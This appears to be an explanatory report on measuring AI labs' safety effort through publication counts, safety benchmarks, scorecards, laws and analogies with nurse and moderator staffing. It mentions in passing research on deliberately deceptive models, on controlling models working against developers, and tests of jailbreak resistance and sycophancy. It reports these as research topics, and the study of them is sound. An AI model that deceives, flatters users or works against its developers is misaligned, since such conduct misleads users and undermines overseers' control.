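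Another reader objected that Google DeepMind does far more research unrelated to language models than the other two labs, especially in the sciences. It can publish this work without helping its competitors, and every such paper lowers its safety share. The reader thought the important measure was how much of the labs' work on their most advanced language models concerned safety, and that nobody could calculate it from public data because the labs publish so little of that work.

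The author asked whether removing the unrelated papers would solve the problem, and expected labs to publish successful results after about six months. The reader replied that only private data would solve it, because the leading labs rarely share research that would improve their best models.

### How secrecy raises the safety share

A lab that withholds most of its capabilities research can appear to do far more safety research than it does. Suppose Larkfield, the invented lab, completes 10 research projects on safety and 90 on capabilities in a year. It publishes 8 of the safety projects and 12 of the capabilities projects. Safety is 10% of its projects but 40% of its publications.

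The size of the error depends on how much more likely the lab is to publish a safety project than a capabilities project. Larkfield publishes 80% of its safety projects and about 13% of its capabilities projects, so a safety project is six times as likely to appear. The published ratio of safety to capabilities projects, 8 to 12, is therefore six times the true ratio of 10 to 90. If safety projects were only twice as likely to appear, the same published share of 40% would mean a true share of 25%. An outsider who sees the 40% doesn't know whether the true share is 10% or 25%.

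The published safety share can also change without any change in the research. If Larkfield doubles its capabilities publications to 24, perhaps to promote a new product, its safety share falls from 40% to 25%. If it stops publishing capabilities research, the share rises to 100%. A lab can therefore raise its share by keeping capabilities research secret, and a trend in the share may reflect a new publication policy.

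Some evidence suggests that Google DeepMind's publication policy has changed. Strauss and colleagues found signs that leading companies and universities published less AI research in 2024 than in 2023, and that the drop was particularly steep at Google DeepMind. They cite reporting that the lab may have held back research for competitive reasons, and add that it had moved from pure research towards building Gemini. If most of the missing papers were about capabilities, the drop could explain the slight rise in the share of the lab's papers that are about safety.

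Evidence about the wider industry suggests the same, though less directly. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that industry-funded papers grew from less than 2% of AI papers in 2015 to more than 11% in 2020. Their share then fell by 14%, which would leave it at about 9.5%. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) reports that the share of papers with an industry author at five AI conferences has also declined since peaking between 2018 and 2021. Both studies cover many companies besides the leading labs, and a share can fall just because universities publish more. But Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* also concludes that the leading labs are disclosing less.

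Labs withhold safety research too. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) gives several reasons. Some safety methods also make models more capable, so publishing them could help a competitor. Research on making models resist attacks could show attackers what they have to defeat. Some researchers may just not want to write a paper. If a lab held back safety and capabilities research equally often, safety's share of its publications would be accurate even if it published very little. Safety researchers at Google DeepMind had told the January study's author that getting permission to publish was harder there, which would make that lab's share too low.

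### Counts with different rules

In a study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, Delaney and colleagues counted papers on developing AI systems that are unlikely to pose large-scale risks from accidents or misuse. A paper qualified if Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind had published it on its website, or if its first author listed one of those labs as an affiliation. They found 80 such papers from January 2022 to July 2024. Unlike the January study's author, they read the abstracts as well as the titles, and they read the rest of a paper when they were unsure.

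They didn't count the labs' other research, so their study doesn't show what share of the total was safety research. Capabilities research that the labs withheld therefore doesn't skew their count, but the 80 papers could be a large or a small part of the labs' work.

Even careful researchers can miss papers. Delaney and colleagues left some out of their first version because of a coding error. In an online discussion of *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, a reader familiar with interpretability research estimated that the corrected data still lacked about half of Google DeepMind's interpretability work from that period. One of the researchers replied that most of the missing papers had no link on the company's website and none of the search terms in their titles. The team decided not to add them because correcting the count for only one lab would have made the comparison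 less consistent.

The labs also differ in what they call a paper. The team counted Anthropic's "Circuits Updates", a series of short research notes, because Anthropic's website listed them as papers. Google DeepMind may apply a stricter standard, in which case the same amount of work would produce fewer papers there.

A newer count comes from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a scorecard that gives labs credit for published safety research. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The index counts work that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm from misaligned or misused AI, and excludes research on capabilities and hallucinations. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs a project that tracks the labs' safety practices, compiled the entries up to July 2025, and the institute added the rest.

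| Year | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 7 | 2 | 13 |
| 2024 | 11 | 12 | 11 |
| 2025 | 20 | 9 | 9 |
| 2026, to 31 May | 8 | 5 | 7 |
| Total | 46 | 28 | 40 |

Anthropic's safety papers nearly tripled between 2023 and 2025, but the January study found that its safety share fell over the same period. Both findings could be right if Anthropic's other publications grew even faster. Google DeepMind's safety papers fell from 13 to 9, while its safety share rose slightly.

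The order of the labs changes again if we count only papers at major conferences. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers that three leading machine-learning conferences accepted from 2019 to mid-2026. The model classed 2,328 of them (4.2%) as AI safety. Google DeepMind had at least one author on 107 of the safety papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. Anthropic was first on the Future of Life Institute's list but is last of the three here, probably because it publishes so much on its own websites.

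Counting a paper when any of its authors works at a lab also gives the lab credit for work that others led. Google DeepMind led only 42 of its 107 papers. On the rest, its researchers often advised or worked with people at universities and other organisations. Such contributions are real but usually smaller than leading the project.

Strauss and colleagues divided the credit for shared papers, so if two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI got credit for half a paper. They also used a wider definition, which covered the reliability of AI products as well as safety. By this count, 16% of papers on generative AI from five leading companies were about safety and reliability, compared with 12% from six American universities. The comparison probably overstates the companies' relative focus on safety, because they have more reason than universities to keep capabilities research secret.

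### Safety tests that measure general ability

Each of these counts depends on someone deciding which papers are about safety. In a 2024 study of 26 chat models, Ren and colleagues found that scores on two tests of human preferences closely followed general ability. They found the same problem in many other safety tests.

The table gives the correlation between models' capabilities scores and their results on some of these tests. Higher results always mean safer behaviour, so a negative correlation means that more capable models tended to do worse.

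| Test | What a good result means | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long texts; used in research on scalable oversight | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Shows little bias towards stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resists prompts that people wrote to get round its safeguards | −31.4% |
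| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the answer the user prefers | −66.8% |
| WMDP biosecurity | Lacks knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety tests they examined were closely tied to a model's general ability and to the amount of computing used to train it. Better results on those tests don't necessarily mean a model is safer overall, because scores on some other safety tests fall as general ability rises. A bigger model might know more about ethics, but it would probably also know more about biological weapons.

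The choice of formula can determine whether a test measures safety or ability. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Researchers often measure calibration with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the model's stated probability and the actual outcome. A model that gives every yes-or-no answer with 50% confidence and is right half the time is perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is 0.25. A model that is always certain and always right gets the best possible score, 0. The Brier score mixes calibration with accuracy. Across chat models, its correlation with accuracy was 95.5%, compared with 20.1% for a measure of calibration error alone.

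These findings are a reason to distrust a count of papers labelled "safety". According to Ren and colleagues, people often treat research as safety research because a safety team or a famous safety researcher produced it, even when it closely resembles ordinary capabilities work. The label can also bring companies good publicity and help researchers win grants from funders who care about safety. A language model given only a paper's title is unlikely to detect a wrong label.

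Excluding the doubtful papers could greatly reduce the counts. In the study by Delaney and colleagues, 31 of the 80 papers fell into the largest category, better use of human feedback. They note that the main commercial benefit of such research is more helpful models. Leaving out the whole category would reduce the total to 49, but that would be too strict, because the category also includes research far removed from improving a product, such as debate. In debate, two AI systems argue and a person judges, so that people can oversee work they couldn't evaluate alone.

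A high correlation doesn't prove that a particular paper is useless for safety, either. Suppose a researcher trains the same model in two ways and finds that one version repeats fewer misconceptions. The two versions may have the same general ability, so the improvement could come from the training method. Ren and colleagues accept that comparisons within one model can avoid the problem, but argue that researchers tend to abandon such precautions once a test becomes popular. They also didn't examine interpretability, which had no well-established tests and accounts for 657 of the 2,328 safety papers in the conference count, or 28%.

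Later research suggests that the link between safety scores and ability is less stable than a single correlation implies. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) ran four safety tests for AI agents on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. In one, R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and decides which were unsafe. The test's usual score, F1, rewards a model for catching unsafe records and correlated at 0.76 with general knowledge. But the fraction of harmless records that a model correctly recognised correlated at only 0.16.

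F1 also has a more basic weakness, which is that a program can outscore some models by answering "unsafe" every time. If a fraction *p* of the records are unsafe, that program scores 2*p*/(1 + *p*). In R-Judge *p* is 52.7%, so it would score 0.69. Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. A higher F1 in a paper might therefore only mean that the model answers "unsafe" more often.

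Wang and colleagues also found that models ranked differently on different safety tests. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, had the best result of 18 models on a test of whether agents carry out harmful tasks, but was the worst at recognising harmless records. It may have looked safe on the first test partly because it was too weak to finish the tasks. Two papers that both report progress on "agent safety" could therefore be about nearly unrelated things.

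Their results also show that correlations from small samples can be unreliable. The 0.16 correlation was 0.85 when they had tested only nine models. The correlations of more than 80% in the 2024 paper are based on 26 models, so they are unlikely to disappear, but small differences between tests may mean little.

### What outsiders can learn from publications

Publication counts are more useful for comparing topics than for measuring a lab's total effort. Delaney and colleagues found 19 papers on interpretability, most of them from Anthropic, but only one in which researchers deliberately created a model with a fault, such as deception, to study it. They found none on controlling a model that might be working against its developers. They expected slow progress without outside support in three neglected areas: deliberately faulty models, risks from interactions between AI systems, and systems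 that are safe by design. A charity or government could use these findings to avoid paying for research the labs will do anyway.

Strauss and colleagues found a different gap, in research on misinformation and related problems such as spam. Dividing credit between authors, they counted 8 papers from companies and 53 from universities. However, a lab can work on a topic without publishing papers that these counts include. The conference count includes only five papers on deliberately faulty models, but Anthropic has published such work on its alignment site.

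Counts also show how open a lab is. The Future of Life Institute lists no qualifying safety research from xAI, the French company Mistral, or the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai, so outsiders have none to check or build on. A lab with a count of zero may still do safety work. Z.ai, for example, told the institute that it logs its staff's use of its models and analyses every interaction for abnormal activity.

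Publication counts also miss much of the testing at larger labs. Labs often report tests for dangerous capabilities in a model card or system card, a document they release with a new model. The Future of Life Institute and Strauss and colleagues both exclude these documents from their counts. A team could spend months testing whether a model helps people make biological weapons and persuade the company to delay the release without adding anything to either count.

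The work of safeguards staff rarely appears in publications. Strauss and colleagues found only four papers in their collection that covered moderating and filtering what models produce, although the labs rely on systems that do this every day.

A count also gives a minor result the same weight as a breakthrough, as another reader objected in the discussion of *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*. Citations by other researchers are a rough guide to which papers outsiders found useful. Strauss and colleagues credited OpenAI with the equivalent of 64 papers on generative AI and 17,709 citations. But their data had no citations for OpenAI's 2022 paper on training models to follow instructions, which had about 13,000, enough to raise OpenAI's total by almost three quarters. That paper is one of OpenAI's most influential, but it is also among the hardest to classify as safety or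 capabilities because it is about training from human feedback.

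## What do scorecards and laws ask about safety resources?

Scorecard publishers rate labs against a fixed list of criteria, which can cover research, test results, written promises and company decision-making. The best-known scorecards are the AI Safety Index, SaferAI's ratings and AI Lab Watch. A lab's spending on safety carries almost no weight in the two most detailed ones.

### The AI Safety Index

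The Future of Life Institute publishes its index twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, its staff collected evidence on nine companies for 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. A safety framework is a company's published policy for managing catastrophic risks from its models, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Existential safety covers preparation for AI that could match or exceed human abilities.

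Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the domains closest to their expertise, deciding for themselves how much each indicator mattered. The institute converted the letter grades to numbers (4.0 for an A, 2.0 for a C, 0 for an F), averaged them within each domain, then averaged the six domains.

Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+. OpenAI scored 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, both a C. Meta got a D+, the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. OpenAI had a C+ in the previous edition. It missed a C+ this time by only 0.02, and the institute had added indicators on safety incidents and military use, so the lower grade is weak evidence that OpenAI became less careful.

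None of the 37 indicators measures the number of safety staff, the safety budget or safety's share of compute. One covers the safety research a company publishes, which is an output. Another covers its support for outside researchers, including funding, so a lab can earn credit for funding other people's safety research but not directly for funding its own. The institute chose practices for which it could find meaningful evidence. It can't assess what labs invest in protecting their model weights, for example, because they rarely disclose it.

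Staffing can still affect the grades. Reviewers raised the safety framework grades of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud slightly because both have dedicated safety teams, although neither has published a framework. The institute also found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI and advised the company to "build a substantial safety team", but didn't say how many people would be enough.

### The survey question about staff

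The institute also sends the companies a survey. In one question, it asks those with teams that focus mainly on technical safety research to name each team, describe its work, and estimate its number of full-time equivalent researchers and engineers. It also asks them to distinguish immediate product safety from longer-term research.

The instructions require companies to count each person once, under their main team. The answer is therefore closer to a headcount than to an FTE figure, and it leaves out product staff who work on safety part of the time.

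Five of the nine companies returned the 2026 survey, and only Z.ai gave a number, "10+" people in its Safety Center. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams without giving their sizes. Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute in the December 2025 survey that it had 20 to 30 people across its evaluation, safety and post-training teams. Z.ai may not have cut anyone, since the later answer covers a single team. The earlier figure also included post-training staff, who refine a model after its main training and may spend much of their time making it more useful.

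Z.ai described the Safety Center's work as immediate product safety, such as preventing jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). Someone counting only researchers who work on the long-term control of AI might therefore include none of the 10.

xAI had given the clearest answer a year earlier. It told the Future of Life Institute in the July 2025 survey that it had three AI safety engineers, who did both fundamental research and work such as jailbreak prevention, and one person on product safety. The total of four is close to the two or three people that Mentat later cited. But xAI didn't return the 2026 survey, so the index lost one of its few staff figures.

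OpenAI answered the question in all three surveys and Anthropic in the last two, but neither gave a number. They may not want competitors to know how they divide their researchers, or may expect journalists to turn any number into an unflattering percentage. The question doesn't ask for a company's total workforce, so even with a complete answer, readers would need that figure from another source to calculate a headcount share.

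### SaferAI's ratings

SaferAI, a nonprofit based in France, rates only AI companies' safety frameworks. It published ratings in July 2025, and Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported that even companies known for promoting safety, such as Anthropic, fell far short of strong risk management. SaferAI updated the ratings in July 2026.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) explains SaferAI's method in detail. It assesses 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: risk identification, risk analysis, risk reduction, and governance, which includes who makes decisions and who checks them.

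Each pair received one of seven scores from 0% to 100%. A framework that doesn't mention a practice scores 0%, one that covers it moderately well but with important gaps scores 50%, and one that meets the highest possible standard scores 100%. A company that writes "we may consider" a measure scores lower than one that writes "we will". One researcher scored the first three groups and another scored governance. Two more then checked that the scoring was consistent across companies. For every score, the team published its reasoning and suggested improvements.

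Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Cohere, a Canadian company, came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. The researchers calculated a "peer ceiling" of 51%, which is what a company would score if it matched the best framework on each criterion. This ceiling can exceed every real score. For example, if one company scores 80% and 10% on two equally weighted criteria and another scores 20% and 60%, their averages are 45% and 40%, but the ceiling is the average of 80% and 60%, or 70%.

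The ceiling is good evidence that companies could write stronger frameworks, because each practice that contributes to it resembles one that at least one company has already put in writing. It is weaker evidence that companies could carry out all these practices together. On 24 of the 65 criteria, the best score came from outside the five leading developers, and companies with less capable models may find ambitious promises easier to make because they are less likely to have to act on them.

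Two kinds of criteria mention resources. One is that the company has "an executive risk officer with sufficient resources". Anthropic scored 75% because its Responsible Scaling Officer's duties include overseeing the allocation of sufficient resources to its policy. Most of the other companies scored 0%. But this criterion is worth only about 0.8 points out of 100, because it is one of six in a subgroup that makes up a fifth of the governance score, and governance is a quarter of the total. Anthropic's 75% therefore added about 0.6 points to its overall score.

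The other criteria concern people who look for dangers nobody has thought of yet. To score well, a framework should describe "the resources, time and access given to the internal open-ended red team" and explain why they are adequate. A similar criterion covers outside testers. No company scored above 10% on its processes for finding unknown risks, so readers can learn almost nothing from the frameworks about the resources for that work.

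"Sufficient" is also a vague standard. Stelling and colleagues criticise companies for using words such as "acceptable" without saying what would satisfy them, and the same objection applies here. If Anthropic doubled or halved its safety staff but left its officer's written duties unchanged, its score would stay the same.

Most of the governance criteria concern authority, which a headcount does not measure. A small safety team that can delay a release might do more good than a large one that can only give advice. The criteria cover whether a company has a risk committee of senior managers, whether anyone can challenge the executives, and whether auditors examine its decisions. The median governance score was 20% and the peer ceiling was 75%, the widest gap of the four groups. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies could borrow these practices from banks and airlines, whereas good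 methods for analysing AI risk may not exist yet.

### AI Lab Watch

AI Lab Watch is Zach Stein-Perlman's project to track the labs' safety practices. In *Introducing AI Lab Watch*, he wrote that he had collected actions labs could take to improve safety and evaluated some labs on them. He later rebuilt the scorecard from scratch and last updated it in September 2025. Stelling and colleagues report that it gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

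Their own study put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, at 21% to 20%. They attribute the difference to the evidence used. Meta's framework has more explicit commitments on how it models threats and monitors released models, while Google DeepMind's relies more on words such as "may". AI Lab Watch also considers what labs do outside their frameworks, including the safety research they publish.

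OpenAI's Superalignment team shows how hard it would be to add a fair criterion on compute. In the discussion of AI Lab Watch's launch, one commenter reported hearing OpenAI employees outside the team complain that it had too much compute and they had too little. Fortune later reported that OpenAI had never given the team the 20% of compute it had promised. Both accounts could be true, because a team of about 30 people could receive much less than a fifth of the company's compute and still have far more per person than other employees. A scorecard author outside OpenAI would have had the pledge and some rumours, but no record of how much compute the team used.

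### Grades beside headcounts

The table lists the published grades alongside the available estimates of safety staff. The FTE figures for the first four companies come from the September 2025 field survey, which counted people doing technical safety research and probably missed many people. Z.ai and xAI reported their own figures.

| Company | Safety staff | AI Safety Index, July 2026 | SaferAI study |
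|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40 FTEs | C+ (2.66) | 34% |
| OpenAI | 15 FTEs; about 200 by a different count | C (2.28) | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | 30 FTEs | C (2.01) | 20% |
| Meta | 5 FTEs | D+ (1.32) | 21% |
| Z.ai | 20 to 30 in December 2025; 10 or more in 2026 | D- (0.88) | Not rated |
| xAI | 4 in July 2025 | F (0.65) | 16% |

At first sight, labs with more safety staff seem to get better grades. We can check this by comparing the four labs' ranks in the field survey with their ranks in the index. The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation, 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *n* is the number of labs and *d* is the difference between a lab's two ranks. It is 1 if the two rankings are identical and −1 if one reverses the other.

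Anthropic is first and Meta last in both rankings, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind swap places, which gives a rank correlation of 0.8. Four labs can appear in only 24 different orders, and four of those would match the index at least this well, so a random ranking would have a one in six chance of doing as well. Even a perfect match would have a 1 in 24 chance of occurring at random. With SaferAI's scores in place of the index, the correlation falls to 0.4.

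Mistakes in the headcounts could also change the order. If OpenAI has more safety staff than Anthropic, as the figure of 200 suggests, OpenAI moves from third to first. The correlation with the index happens to stay at 0.8, but OpenAI and Anthropic are now the pair ranked differently from the index.

A more basic problem is that the grades already depend partly on staff. A lab with more safety researchers will usually publish more safety research, which counts toward its grade. Reviewers also gave Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud credit for having safety teams at all. Staff and grades would therefore be somewhat correlated even if the extra staff made no model safer.

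Six companies are enough to test a very strong claim, such as that the lab with more safety staff always gets the better grade. Google DeepMind and OpenAI would disprove that claim if the field survey were right about them. But six companies are too few to separate the effect of staff from other differences. Anthropic, for instance, has a safety officer and an unusual trust that helps choose its board, and it regularly publishes its policies. Any of these might explain its grade better than the size of its safety staff does.

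The table also gives numbers of people rather than shares of headcount. Meta's share would look tiny because most of its employees work on social media and advertising.

### Relying on what companies publish

The scorecards are based mainly on documents that companies choose to publish. A lab with excellent private practices but a thin framework could score worse than a careless lab with a well-written one. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this and add that companies may break the promises that earned them points. xAI, for example, had committed to share its test results but released Grok 4 without a model card.

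They reply that they chose practices that companies should document publicly. They think a low score fairly judges a framework that describes weak risk management, because outsiders can't hold a company to a private rule. That is reasonable for a rating of frameworks, but the score is misleading when people read it as a rating of the company. SaferAI's scale makes this misreading easy because it describes the top scores in terms of exemplary "implementation".

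The Future of Life Institute has a similar difficulty with its survey. It concedes that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume official reports are truthful. A lab could count product trainers as safety staff, and the institute wouldn't know. But the institute also uses some evidence that companies don't control, such as news reports, outside safety benchmarks and assessments by independent research organisations.

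Survey answers can also go out of date or contain errors. In its 2026 answer, OpenAI named Johannes Heidecke as a leader of its safety teams, but Wired reported in July, the month the index came out, that he was leaving. In the institute's published table, OpenAI's answer to another question is about Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, and matches Google DeepMind's answer word for word. The institute appears to have copied it into the wrong column. This probably didn't affect OpenAI's grade much, but a similar error in a staff figure could easily go unnoticed.

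SaferAI's scores have two smaller problems. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates that came third with 24%. The researchers disclose this and publish their reasoning, so readers can check the scores. They also give G42 a governance score of 38% in one table and 42% in another. Governance is a quarter of the total, so the difference could change G42's overall score by about one percentage point, which wouldn't affect its rank.

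The scores also reflect the scorers' opinions about what matters. One of the index's 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be controlled. A careful company that opposed such a ban would get no credit on that indicator. An early critic of AI Lab Watch similarly argued that it seemed to penalise companies for releasing model weights openly when that was not clearly harmful.

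Readers can't tell how much the index's reviewers disagreed, because the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. If four reviewers gave a company a B and three gave it an F, the average would be 1.71, about the same as if all seven gave it a C-. The institute says it lets reviewers choose their own weights to make use of their expertise, but acknowledges that this makes the grades less consistent.

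Stein-Perlman is the most openly doubtful about his own numbers. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, he writes that he doesn't "feel great about the numbers" and mostly sees the scorecard as a collection of information. When a reader asked why the website then displayed so many numbers, he replied that they were much better than nothing and much better than any existing substitute. He may well be right, but the best available numbers can still be too rough to separate two labs a few points apart.

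eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) also tells buyers that the grades don't certify how safely a particular model performs in use.

A scorecard could encourage labs to publish staff figures without rewarding large ones. The Future of Life Institute wants the index to put reputational pressure on companies by making their practices visible and comparable. The index already has an indicator for completing the survey, but a lab can complete the survey without giving staff numbers. The institute could instead give credit for listing safety teams and the number of people in each, whatever the numbers were, so a lab would gain nothing by moving product trainers into the count.

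### What the laws require

Labs can ignore scorecards and withdraw their own promises. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the July index as a sign that voluntary safety commitments were eroding before governments had put a lasting alternative in place. Reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development. A lab could abandon a voluntary staffing target in the same way.

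The European Union comes closest to a legal rule on safety resources. Its AI Act sets duties for companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks from the most capable models. Companies can show that they comply by signing a Code of Practice. Under the code's Safety and Security chapter, management must oversee the resources given to the people responsible for these risks. These resources include staff, money, compute and access to information, and they must be appropriate to the risks. The chapter also commits companies to give the teams that test their models enough time, compute and engineering support.

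This covers almost everything that outsiders have tried to measure, but it sets no minimum and doesn't require a company to publish a headcount. "Appropriate" is as open to interpretation as SaferAI's "sufficient". But companies that sign have to give their frameworks to a regulator, the EU's AI Office, which could ask a lab how many people work on each task and judge whether that was enough, though the public might never see the answer.

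California's SB 53 relies more on public disclosure. Large developers of the most capable models must publish a safety framework, which must also cover risks from models they use only internally. They must describe the internal governance practices that ensure they follow it, but the law doesn't set a number of safety staff, a budget or a share of compute. A developer counts as large if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, and the law covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

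A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The risk of a fine gives labs a reason to avoid precise promises. If a lab promised to employ at least 100 safety researchers but had only 80, anyone with its staff list could show that it had broken the promise. If it had promised "sufficient" staff instead, a prosecutor would have to prove that 80 people were too few.

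The fine is also small compared with the cost of staff. A $1 million fine equals about 14 months' pay at $850,000 a year, the top salary Anthropic advertised for its Frontier Red Team. A lab that cut 20 jobs at that salary would save $17 million a year, so a single fine would do little to stop it, though the bad publicity might cost it more than the fine.

New York's RAISE Act doesn't require a staff figure either. The version the state legislature passed in June 2025 required a developer's safety protocol to name senior staff responsible for compliance, but not to include the number of people working for them. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after agreeing to amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

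None of the three would have required Anthropic to publish its estimate that safety work used 6% of its R&D compute. But lawmakers can require staff figures. The EU already makes large online platforms report on the people who moderate their content.

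## What have other industries learned from counting safety staff?

Outsiders were counting nurses, content moderators and aircraft inspectors before they counted safety staff at AI labs. Hospitals provide the best evidence that more staff can mean less harm, because researchers can compare staffing with patient deaths.

### Nurses and deaths in hospital

The best-known European result, from Aiken and colleagues (2014), is that each additional patient per nurse was associated with a 7% increase in the likelihood that a patient would die within 30 days of admission (reported in Sermeus, 2016, *European Academy of Nursing Science 2016 Summer Conference*). The study was part of RN4CAST, an EU-funded project that collected data from more than 33,000 nurses in 12 countries.

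About 1.2% of the patients in Aiken's study died, according to *The impact of nurse staffing levels and nurse's education on patient mortality*, a later Belgian study. If extra workload causes deaths, raising each nurse's load from six patients to eight would increase the likelihood of death by a factor of 1.07², or about 14%, from 120 deaths per 10,000 patients to roughly 137.

Aiken and colleagues compared different hospitals, so their result is only a correlation. A hospital that can afford more nurses can probably also afford more doctors and better equipment. In *Registered nurse, healthcare support worker, medical staffing levels and mortality*, Griffiths, Ball and colleagues (2016) took account of the numbers of doctors and support workers at 137 English hospital groups. Medical patients were still more likely to die where each nurse had more occupied beds to look after, but the study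 could not rule out every other difference between the hospitals.

A better approach is to compare each ward with itself. *Cost-effectiveness of eliminating hospital understaffing by nursing staff* covers 626,313 admissions at four English hospital groups. A patient's risk of death rose by about 8% for each day in the first five that their ward had fewer registered-nurse hours than its own average. Permanent differences between wards, such as better equipment, can't easily explain this, but a day-to-day change still could, such as a flu outbreak that keeps nurses at home and fills the ward with sicker patients.

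The strongest evidence comes from a 2016 law in the Australian state of Queensland that required some public hospitals to have, on average, at least one nurse for every four patients during the day and one for every seven at night. McHugh and colleagues (2021) compared 27 hospitals that had to follow the rule with 28 that didn't, before the change and two years after it. The odds of death fell by about 11% in the first group and didn't clearly change in the second. *The Effect of Nurse Staffing on Patient Outcomes in Acute Care Hospitals*, a Korean study, also cites evidence that deaths, readmissions and lengths of stay fell when legislation raised staffing.

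The comparison group matters because hospitals change in many ways at once. In the United States, registered-nurse hours per patient rose by 22.9% between 2004 and 2011, according to *Nurse staffing and patient outcomes*. Comparing death rates only at the start and end of that period would have mixed the effect of nurse staffing with that of other medical advances. Queensland's comparison group avoids this mistake, although the state chose which hospitals to cover rather than selecting them at random. The American study described the research on staffing and outcomes as inconclusive, but it came out before the Queensland evaluation.

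### Patients as the denominator

These studies compare nurses with patients, beds or the care a ward normally provides. None of them uses the share of a hospital's employees who are nurses. Hiring billing clerks would lower that share without giving any nurse more patients, just as hiring salespeople lowers the share of safety staff at an AI lab. If a hospital admitted twice as many patients with the same staff, the share would stay the same even though every nurse's workload had doubled.

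The number of patients measures exposure, the amount of activity in which something could go wrong. Some researchers also estimate how much care those patients need. *Association Between Nurse Staffing Coverage and Patient Outcomes* estimated this need for 183,085 patients at eight hospitals in Catalonia. On average, patients needed 4.5 hours of nursing a day, and nurses had 2.6 hours available for each. Where staffing met more than 90% of the need, the risk of death was 59% lower.

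That difference is too large to credit to nursing alone. Sicker patients need more hours of nursing, so the same number of nurses meets less of their need. These patients are also more likely to die regardless of the nursing they get. If the researchers didn't fully adjust for how sick patients were, their results would overstate the benefit of good staffing.

An AI lab could report similar figures for some of its safety staff. Larkfield, the invented lab with 250 safeguards staff, could publish the number of flagged accounts per analyst, or the fraction of them that anyone reviews. It could also compare the hours needed for its planned tests of new models with the hours its testers have. These figures would show whether staffing had kept up with the work, even if Larkfield had also hired 3,000 salespeople.

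Alignment researchers have no obvious equivalent of a patient, because their problem doesn't get harder as a model gains users.

We can't apply the 7% figure to AI labs either. Registered nurses hold a licence, so researchers rarely argue about who is one, and hospitals record thousands of deaths a year. There are only a few leading AI labs, and the catastrophes that worry their alignment researchers haven't happened. Even in a job as clearly defined as nursing, a plain headcount leaves out qualifications. Nursing research found that every 10% increase in nurses with bachelor's degrees was associated with a 7% lower likelihood of death.

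### From "safety and security" to moderators by language

Social media companies have a problem much closer to that of AI labs, because "safety" can describe many jobs. In 2021 Facebook, now Meta, said it had 40,000 employees working on safety and security and had spent more than $13 billion on these efforts since 2016 (Wagner, 2021, *Facebook says it has spent $13 billion on safety and security efforts*). Only about 15,000 of the 40,000 were content reviewers, according to company figures in Social Media Today's *Does X now have a lot fewer moderators than other apps*. Content reviewers, who include contractors, decide whether posts break the rules.

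A company can also cite a large total to avoid a more specific question. Facebook declined to tell a Canadian parliamentary committee where its moderators were and pointed to its safety and security team of 35,000, according to a transcript on openparliament.ca. Meta answered a question about adequate resources with the figure of 40,000 on disinfocode.eu, where companies report on their commitments under an EU code on disinformation.

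DFRLab's *Learning more about platforms from the first Digital Services Act transparency disclosures* (2023) explains that the Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU law on online services, requires the largest platforms to report their moderation staff for each of the EU's 24 official languages. The first reports showed gaps that a total would have hidden. X, formerly Twitter, had nearly 2,300 moderators but only one who spoke Dutch, for about 9 million users in the Netherlands, the Daily Dot reported. TikTok had more than 6,000 moderators for the EU in 2024 but none dedicated to Maltese (Kroet, 2024, *TikTok rolls out more European content oversight*).

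Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) repeats the figure of around 40,000, four years after the company first used it. But it also lists reviewers by language, who total 7,932, about a fifth of that figure. Of these, 5,199 work in Spanish and Portuguese, and Meta says its teams in those languages provide global coverage. The other 22 languages have 2,733 reviewers. Meta also has about 4,600 reviewers worldwide for material such as nudity, which they can judge without knowing the language.

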